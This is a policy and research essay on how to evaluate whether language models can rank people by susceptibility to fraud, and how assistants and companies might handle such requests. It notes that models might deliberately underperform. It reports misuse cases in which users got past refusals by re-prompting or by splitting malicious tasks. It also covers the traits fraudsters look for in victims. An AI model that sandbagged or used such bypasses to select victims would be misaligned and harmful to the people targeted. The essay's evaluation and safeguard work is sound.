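Even the age baseline takes some care, because studies disagree on the effect of age. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that older people were more susceptible to phishing. But in *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors*, Formisano, Gentile and colleagues (2026) studied 1,086 people with an average age of 31 and found that the older ones were better at spotting phishing. Researchers should set aside a practice group, use it to learn whether older or younger people are more likely to comply, and score every method on the remaining people.

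The practice group would also supply the examples for the response model. In *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried seven standard machine-learning methods on questionnaires from 1,105 volunteers, and the best classified 89% of people correctly. But accuracy is a poor measure here. If 10% of a panel complied, a method could be right 90% of the time by predicting that nobody would, and it would not help a fraudster choose targets.

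A response model built from survey answers would probably be weaker than Epsilon's, which was trained on purchases. The test could then exaggerate the AI model's uplift, unless participants agreed to share some of their purchase history.

The human analyst should work from the same records as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and much of that standard would apply here. It calls for developers to describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline and how those people's task differed from the model's. Time would be one difference, because a person can't read 2,000 files in an afternoon. The results should therefore include how long each ranking took.

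Suppose 2,000 people remain after the researchers set aside the practice group, and 200 of them complied with the simulated scam. Each method picks the 200 people it considers most likely to comply:

| Method | Compliers among the 200 picked | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20 (on average) | 1.0 |
| Age alone | 30 | 1.5 |
| Human analyst | 40 | 2.0 |
| Response model | 45 | 2.25 |
| Language model | 60 | 3.0 |

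The language model's uplift depends on the fraudster's best alternative. For a fraudster who has a response model, the uplift is only 15 people, or a third more. The language model finds twice as many compliers as age alone, but that comparison overstates the uplift because the response model also does better than age. A fraudster with no known victims cannot build a response model, so his best alternative is the human analyst, and the language model would find him 20 more people than the analyst would. The researchers should report the comparisons with both the response model and the analyst, because they apply to different fraudsters.

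### What 2,000 people can establish

Another panel of 2,000 people would give somewhat different results. Finding 60 compliers among 200 people is consistent with a true lift from about 2.4 to 3.7. For age, the range is about 1.1 to 2.1. The test would therefore show that the model ranks people better than age does, but not precisely how much better.

The comparison with the response model is less certain. If the two lists had nobody in common, the range for the model's advantage of 15 would run from about −2 to 32, so the advantage could be luck. Overlap between the lists would narrow the range. Without overlap, researchers would need roughly 14,000 people, about as many as in the panel in *Phishing in Organizations*, to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of one-fifth.

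The fake-agency panel has 644 people, 106 of whom complied. A test on it could probably detect a rise in lift from 1.5 to 3 in the top tenth, but not a rise from 1.5 to 2, which would mean finding 21 compliers instead of 16. The usual formulas might also make such results look more certain than they are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars calculated this way are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, and recommends other methods.

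Researchers could also fool themselves by trying many ways of presenting the records and reporting the best result. Some experimenting is reasonable, because presentation may affect how well a model predicts. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), for example, tests whether it helps to sort a person's survey answers into background, approach to decisions and preferences. Researchers building a victim-selection test should experiment on the practice group, then fix one format and one main comparison before scoring predictions for everyone else. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a phishing experiment at a hospital, similarly used a single test of clicking behaviour, chosen in advance, and treated its smaller survey as exploratory.

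### Willingness and skill

A model that refuses to rank people by how easy they are to deceive may still be good at it, so the test should measure willingness and skill separately. Lukošiūtė and Swanda did this for questions about hacking. GPT-4 answered 99% of their questions but got 52% right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% and got 33% right. Willingness also depended heavily on wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% of the requests in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's set, but with only 8% in an older set that was more openly criminal.

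To measure willingness, researchers would record how often a model agrees to rank people when the user gives a criminal purpose, a protective purpose or none. They could use invented people for this, because they would not need to know whether the ranking was right.

To measure skill, researchers would score only the rankings the model produced. Suppose a model refuses half the time and has a lift of three when it agrees. Counting each refusal as a random ranking, which has a lift of one, would bring its average down to two, but a fraudster who got past the refusals would still get a lift of three. Developers can avoid this problem by testing an internal version not trained to refuse. STREAM asks them to report which safeguards were active during a test, so readers would know which version produced the result.

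A model might also agree to the task and then rank people carelessly or deliberately badly. As a check, researchers could ask it to predict something harmless from the same records, such as who returned a follow-up questionnaire. If it did that well but ranked people by susceptibility no better than chance, it might be holding back. But susceptibility might also be harder to predict, so this check could raise a suspicion but not confirm it.

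### Why invented people are not enough

Testing this skill on synthetic profiles would be cheaper and would protect privacy. But it would have the same weakness as the simulated buyers in the marketplace test, because a model could score well just by matching the profile writer's stereotypes of groups such as lonely widows.

Asking digital twins to play the victims would not remove this problem. Peng and colleagues found that twins built from people's full records answered more like twins built from demographics alone than like the people themselves. The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of 164 measures, and tended to be too knowledgeable and rational. A panel of twins might therefore contain too few victims, and the twins who were deceived might not match the people who would be. Kinzinger and Hartmann's results suggest that twins may improve, but researchers would still need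 responses from real people to check whether they had.

### Simulated scams and real losses

No ethical experiment can take people's savings, so every panel measures an earlier step in the fraud. The number of people who count as complying then depends heavily on how compliance is defined. Yu and colleagues counted 16% of their participants as complying, but only about 12% gave personal information and just under 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. If only those who gave the digits counted, the panel would contain about 30 compliers instead of 106.

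Some experiments have measured something a little closer to payment. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes one in which a research assistant phoned people who had fallen for telemarketing scams before and offered to help them apply for a government grant for a fee of $279. Participants only had to say whether they would accept a package containing information and an invoice, so some who accepted would presumably never have paid.

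Tests in which people know they are looking for phishing are weaker substitutes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues gave the same participants a laboratory test of telling phishing from safe emails. Those who did worse tended to be more susceptible to phishing in their own inboxes, but the correlation was only 0.21, so each result explains about 4% of the variation in the other. A model that predicted laboratory scores well might still predict behaviour at home poorly.

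Researchers could ask participants for permission to check later whether they had lost money to a real fraud. At the rate found in the Health and Retirement Study sample, about 125 people in a panel of 2,000 would report a fraud over four years. That would be enough to check roughly whether people the model ranked highly were more likely to lose money.

### Consent and capacity

Simulated scams work only if people do not expect them, so full consent is impossible. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants agreed to a study of how well they "understand themselves and others", and learned about the emails only afterwards. Yu and colleagues' participants had agreed to yearly assessments and data sharing, and an ethics board approved the fake agency without further consent. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, the researchers found earlier fraud victims for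 the telephone experiment through the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company, without asking the victims first.

Researchers usually explain the deception afterwards in a debriefing, which corrects the false belief and lets people withdraw their data. But *Honesty in Human Subject Research* points out that nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider asking people in advance to accept some deception. It lets an ethics board waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

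A simulated scam might meet those conditions, but a later ranking test probably would not, because the researchers can ask participants for permission. After the debriefing, participants can decide whether an AI model may see their records and try to work out whether they complied. Agreeing to the original study should not count as agreeing to this. People who complied might be embarrassed and refuse more often, which would distort the panel. All of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants let the researchers keep their data, which is encouraging, but nobody had asked them about being ranked.

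The hardest cases are people with cognitive decline. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues included only people with normal cognition. Yu and colleagues included 82 people with dementia, but the pandemic disrupted the debriefing. It was still under way when they published their results in September 2023, nearly two years after the calls, and some participants may have forgotten the call by then. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, an experiment at a Dutch ministry, everyone received a debriefing the day after the last phishing email.

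Someone with dementia may have consented to research years ago but now be unable to decide whether to take part in a ranking test. A relative could decide for them, but relatives sometimes take the person's money. A first test should probably include only people who can decide for themselves. That test would not measure whether a model can find people with dementia, so a developer should not cite it as evidence that the model can't. A later study could include people with dementia if an existing cohort had independent checks on their capacity to decide and a way for participants to refuse.

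### What to publish and what to keep private

Fraudsters could copy parts of a published test. They would learn little from the basic design, since anyone who records which targets paid can already check a ranking against those records. The labelled records, the fitted response model and the format that produced the best rankings would be more useful to them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda published their hacking questions partly because AI companies had already documented similar abilities. That reason is weaker for victim selection because nobody has shown publicly that a language model can do it well. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their reports, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that transparency should cover procedures and checks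 on validity but not necessarily the live test questions.

Researchers could publish the protocol, the baselines, and each method's lift with its margin of error. Approved researchers could work with the practice group in a secure environment. An independent custodian would keep the remaining records, run each model on them without letting its developer store the data, and return only a score. The custodian would have to limit how often anyone could submit a ranking, because someone who saw enough scores could work out who had complied.

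A private panel would also keep the answers out of models' training data. The data from Formisano and colleagues' and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiments are public and convenient for a pilot, but a model may already have been trained on them. Even with a private panel, the result itself could help criminals. If a named model found twice as many victims as the best alternative, fraudsters would learn from the published result which model to try, so the custodian might give the developer time to add safeguards before naming the model.

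## How assistants should handle requests to rank people by susceptibility

AI companies have to decide, before such a test exists, what an assistant should do when someone uploads a list of names and asks who would be easiest to deceive. Refusing every time would also hinder people who want the ranking in order to prevent fraud.

### Who wants a ranking for protection

Estimating someone's susceptibility is protective when the aim is to warn, support or safeguard them. FedPayments Improvement's *Anyone Can be a Victim*, an article on a Federal Reserve website for the payments industry, lists what criminals look for in a target, including loneliness, grief, isolation from family and signs of wealth, and advises banks to study the same groups of customers. A bank that knows which scams affect which customers can write better warnings, and its fraud team can recognise a scam earlier from unusual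 deposits or payment requests.

When British investigators seize a lead list from fraudsters, a national scams team passes the names to local councils, whose trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law, visit the people on it. National Trading Standards has also supplied call-blocking devices to people at particular risk from scam calls. It doesn't have enough devices for everyone who might benefit, so somebody has to choose who gets one.

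In the United States, adult protective services investigate the abuse and exploitation of older and disabled adults, and they sort incoming reports by urgency because they can't visit everyone on the same day. Fraud researchers need lists too. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed hundreds of people in households that had paid money to mail scams, which was possible only because postal inspectors had recorded the addresses.

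A fraud-prevention officer with time for 50 visits and a fraudster with time for 50 calls would want many of the same names. Their ideal lists would differ slightly, since the officer might visit a man with £300 in savings because losing it would ruin him, while the fraudster would skip him for someone richer. But an assistant could not tell from the ranking alone which of them had asked for it, and whether the ranking helps or harms people depends on what the user does with it.

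### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act takes the user's purpose into account. Article 5(1)(b), in force since February 2025, bans an AI practice if it meets four conditions:

- somebody sells, deploys or uses an AI system;
- the system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour;
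- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to eucrim, a European law journal.

One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is a system that targets older people with scams by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity. Another is an algorithm that shows adverts for predatory loans and similar products to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. The second example involves choosing victims, since the algorithm decides who sees the advert. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, points out on its *Prohibited practices* page.

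It is less clear whether the ban covers a ranking that a human fraudster then uses to make phone calls. The fraudster has used an AI system, and the Commission's reference to exploitation that a system "enabled" suggests that he could be liable. It is harder to say whether the company behind the assistant would be. The Commission would ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. A company whose assistant sorted any list by gullibility on request would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

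The ban also leaves out loneliness, which is among the traits that criminals look for. The European Commission says that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting it might still break a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, but a sorted list contains no such technique, so a list of lonely 50-year-olds might escape both bans.

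Under the guidelines, a banking system may take a customer's age or economic situation into account if the system is designed to protect and support vulnerable people and complies with other laws. Using the same data could therefore be lawful in a bank's warning system but unlawful in a scam.

Well-meaning organisations may overlook data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may use information about health only with explicit consent or under one of a few exceptions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to ordinary data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. If a charity asked a model to work out from members' emails who might have dementia, the guesses would probably count as health data. British law has an exception that suits fraud prevention well. It sometimes lets an organisation use health data without consent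 to protect the finances of an adult whose illness or disability makes it harder for them to protect their own.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have the broadest prohibition. They forbid users to exploit people's vulnerabilities and also forbid "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling. Read literally, the second rule bars a charity from ranking its members by susceptibility just as it bars a fraudster. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners whose work benefits society. It gives national security and law enforcement as an example but does not mention social care.

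Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, disability or circumstances. It also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent, but that is different from scoring how readily they trust others, which is what a fraudster would want to know. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* comes closer to covering rankings by susceptibility. Its examples of forbidden surveillance include analysing personal information to build profiles based on people's protected attributes.

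Anthropic allows analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a bank account. A bank could probably use Claude to look for signs that a consenting customer is being scammed. This exception would not cover a user who has a stranger's data.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans scams, monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. It has no separate rule about exploiting vulnerable people. Google may make exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

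All three companies clearly forbid ranking people in order to defraud them. They differ on ranking people to protect them, and none of their policies covers what an assistant should do when it can't tell which purpose the user has.

### How models respond now

No published test appears to have measured how often assistants agree to rank people by susceptibility when users give different reasons. The nearest evidence is about surveillance. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that two linked Iranian units had used 16 Claude accounts, and that one of them belonged to an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiles and propaganda, but it helped with much of the surveillance software. One resulting tool, a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, collected people's identities from social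 networks. The organisation also analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

A Chinese espionage operation came much closer to victim selection than the earlier case of the stolen browsing data, because Claude compared people rather than websites. The operators were trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. They had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, which Claude turned into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. Claude also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. It declined several other requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether the people with high scores were easier to recruit.

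Some users got help after an initial refusal. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on people the authorities considered a threat to stability, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. An Iranian malware developer met refusals on nine out of ten openly malicious requests but had more success after splitting the work into smaller tasks.

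These cases show how safeguards can fail, but not how often they do, since Anthropic cannot report on users it never caught. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI reported similar misuse in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), saying it had banned accounts linked to China that had used its models for targeted profiling and research on critics.

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in 2025, reporters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused when the intention to defraud was clear, but the reporters still obtained several dozen emails. Grok's email came with a warning not to use it in real life. The reporters picked nine emails, which Heiding and Lermen sent to 108 older volunteers. According to MediaPost, five of the nine drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by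 Claude.

The chatbots also advised the reporters on the best time of day to send the emails. Timing is a small part of selection, because susceptibility varies with the moment as well as the person. Such help can look harmless, since companies that send newsletters ask the same question. The AI Security Institute's more recent tests likewise found that models gave more help when a request sounded innocent.

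### Four policies and five requests

A company could give its assistant one of four policies. The assistant could refuse to rank individuals at all. It could refuse but offer findings about groups, such as that lonely people report more repeated fraud. It could rank people when the result goes to them or to someone who protects them. Or it could rank people only for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

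The table shows how these policies apply to five requests. A charity wants to know which members to call first. An anonymous user uploads names and social media posts and asks who is most gullible. A student asks what makes people vulnerable to fraud. A marketer wants to find the most responsive pensioners. A developer wants help building a tool that scores people's susceptibility.

| Request | Refuse individual ranking | Offer group findings only | Help the person or their protector | Require verified access |
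|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's call list | Refuses | Explains risk factors, and the charity sorts the list itself | Ranks the members, if it believes the charity | Ranks the members once the company has checked the charity |
| Anonymous upload | Refuses | Refuses to rank, but gives general information | Refuses | Refuses |
| Student's question | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers, unless the check covers the whole topic |
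| Marketer's pensioners | Refuses | Describes older customers as a group | Refuses | May help, if the firm passes the check |
| Developer's scoring tool | May help, because the request names nobody | May help, for the same reason | Depends on who will receive the scores | Helps developers who pass the check |

The student's question is the easiest to handle. Research on who falls for fraud is public, and social workers, journalists and families all need it. A fraudster would learn from it that past victims often pay again, but people who buy lead lists already know that, so refusing to discuss the subject would keep very little from him.

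The anonymous upload is nearly as easy to decide, because no policy allows it. It becomes harder when the user replies that he is collecting names for a church visiting group. Anyone can claim that, so it should not change the answer. The assistant can still help a real church group by suggesting how to organise visits or what to tell people about current scams.

### The marketer and the developer

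The marketer's request closely resembles what Epsilon's fraudulent clients wanted. A legitimate firm might have a good reason to advertise hearing aids or cruises to older people, but it would normally want to reach those interested in the product. An assistant can help the firm predict interest from its own customers' purchases, but it should not look for pensioners who will respond to anything.

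Findings about groups can be harmful in marketing. *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* (Dixit) describes a leaked 23-page document that explained how advertisers could reach young people at moments when they needed "a confidence boost". The document noted that their posts from Monday to Thursday were about building confidence. Facebook replied that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. But an advertiser could act on such a finding without any names, by buying adverts between Monday and Thursday. An assistant that gives group findings should therefore still refuse to turn them into a plan for reaching people at their weakest.

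As the Epsilon case showed, a marketer is much harder to catch if he doesn't mention pensioners and asks only who will answer his next mailing. The assistant could ask to see the letter, which an honest firm could easily provide, but a dishonest one could supply a false letter. Refusing all response modelling would block a large amount of normal business. No rule about susceptibility rankings can solve this problem. The company that runs the assistant has a better chance of catching him, because it can look for signs such as complaints, false identities and links to accounts it has already banned.

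A policy that bans only the ranking of individuals would still let a developer request a scoring tool. The tool contains no names when the developer asks for it, so an assistant that followed the policy literally would build it. The developer could then score a million people without asking the assistant again. Claude refused the Iranian units' requests for profiles but helped them with software, which suggests that this is a practical problem. An assistant should treat a request for the tool like a request for the list it would produce.

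That would not rule out fraud-prevention software. A bank's developer can ask for a system that flags an unusual transfer, holds it and asks the customer a few questions. The system would judge whether the transfer fits the account's history and would not need to estimate how gullible the customer is.

### A recommended default

By default, an assistant should not rank or score identifiable people by how easy they are to deceive, or build tools that do so, whatever reason the user gives. It should still answer general questions about susceptibility, help people assess their own risk and help a carer protect a particular person. Organisations that need individual rankings to protect people should be able to get them through verified access.

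The main argument for this default is that a ranking helps a fraudster more than it helps someone trying to protect people. A fraudster will approach the people at the top of the list. A charity that advises the same people prevents a loss only if a fraudster would otherwise have deceived them and they remember the advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model ranks the earlier file of 500 people, ten of whom would comply with a scam, with a lift of three. A fraudster making 50 calls would then deceive three people instead of one, so the ranking would give him two extra victims. A charity making 50 visits would likewise reach two extra people who would comply. If a visit halves a person's chance of complying, and one in ten of these people would face such a scam before the advice wears off, the ranking would help the charity prevent 0.1 losses on average (2 × 0.5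 × 0.1). Twenty such charities would have to use the ranking to offset the two extra victims of one fraudster.

On these figures, an assistant that ranked people for everyone who asked would do more harm than good if more than one in 21 of those users were fraudsters. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of fraudsters. The threshold would be higher if visits worked better or scams were more common. But a fraudster would still do more harm with a list than an honest user would do good, unless nearly everyone on it was going to face a scam anyway.

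Fraudsters can also buy lead lists, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Suppose the fraudster could buy a list that led him to two victims in 50 calls. The model's ranking would then give him only one extra victim, and ranking people for every user who asked would do more harm than good once one user in 11 was a fraudster. A refusal would hinder him more where no broker sells a list, as with a new kind of scam.

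A fraudster who is refused can also turn to an open model that he runs himself. In Anthropic's cases of risky biological research, one platform for virologists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. But a bird-flu researcher used two weaker Claude models because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones, and Anthropic judged that this substantially limited the help the researcher received. Refusals therefore push some people towards other models, and the benefit of refusing depends on how much worse those models are at the task. Nobody has measured that difference for ranking people by susceptibility. If a small open model did it just as well, the case for refusing would be much weaker.

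### Carers and charities

Refusals could harm carers, so the default should allow assistants to help them. A woman who fears that a caller is deceiving her father needs to know whether the caller's story fits a known scam, how to raise the subject without humiliating him, and what his bank can do. The assistant can help with all of this without ranking him against anyone, for example by reading a suspicious letter he has received.

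When a daughter asks how to protect her father from being deceived, an assistant should be more careful about telling her how easily he could be persuaded, or by what, than about suggesting practical protection, because relatives can be exploiters themselves. A call blocker or an alert on large payments is useful to an honest daughter and of little use to a dishonest one. A prediction of what would persuade him to sign a document would be useful to both.

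The charity loses more than the carer, because it does want an ordered list. The assistant can still order the list by facts the charity has recorded for its own work, such as who asked for a call or who has gone longest without one. A spreadsheet could do the same, so this gives very little help to a fraudster posing as the charity. The assistant would help him much more if it read the notes on each member and inferred who was lonely, confused or too trusting.

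If the charity first calls the people who have waited longest, it may miss some who are in danger. If it has reason to think the difference is large, it should apply for verified access.

### What verification should check

Anthropic argues for verified access in biology. It reasons that a filter cannot reliably detect a scientist's intentions, so it cannot on its own both allow beneficial research and prevent harm. Anthropic would rely on evidence about the user's account and institution, and would keep enough data to spot misuse. Under its Usage Policy, users can already apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the policy mentions no programme for banks, councils or charities that want to prevent fraud.

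Checking who the user is would not be enough, because Epsilon would have passed an identity check. The company offering access should also check where the ranking will go and what the recipient may do with it. A bank might agree to use the scores only for warnings and payment checks, to keep them from its sales staff, and never to pass them on. The bank would have to keep records that an auditor could compare with what customers received.

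Verification changes the earlier calculation by making fraudsters rarer among the users who get rankings. On the same assumptions, if one verified user in 100 were a fraudster, the other 99 would prevent about ten losses and the fraudster would cause two. A bank should do better than a charity, because it can watch an account for years and is more likely to be there when a scam begins.

Small organisations would find the process harder than banks would. A village lunch club is unlikely to have a data-protection officer or time to negotiate a contract. A council or a national charity could hold the access and pass on requests for visits, so the club knows whom to call without seeing anyone's score. Even then, some clubs will give up, and some of the people they would have called may lose money. Companies should measure this harm from the default by asking the organisations they turn away.

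People could also object to verified users labelling anyone as gullible, because the label is disrespectful and often wrong. Most people with high scores on the six-question vulnerability scale reported no fraud over the next four years. If a bank had blocked large payments for all of them, most would have lost some control over their money for no benefit. The errors could also fall unfairly on particular groups. A model might rank the oldest people as most susceptible because it associates age with confusion, although age poorly predicted who complied in the studies of older adults.

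A bank can reduce this harm by using a score to decide whom to offer help, and by judging each payment on evidence about that payment. It should tell customers that it does this and let them opt out. People may still find the offer insulting, but it need not be based on a judgement about their character. For example, a trading standards officer who visits somebody on a seized list can truthfully say that criminals have their name and are likely to try again.
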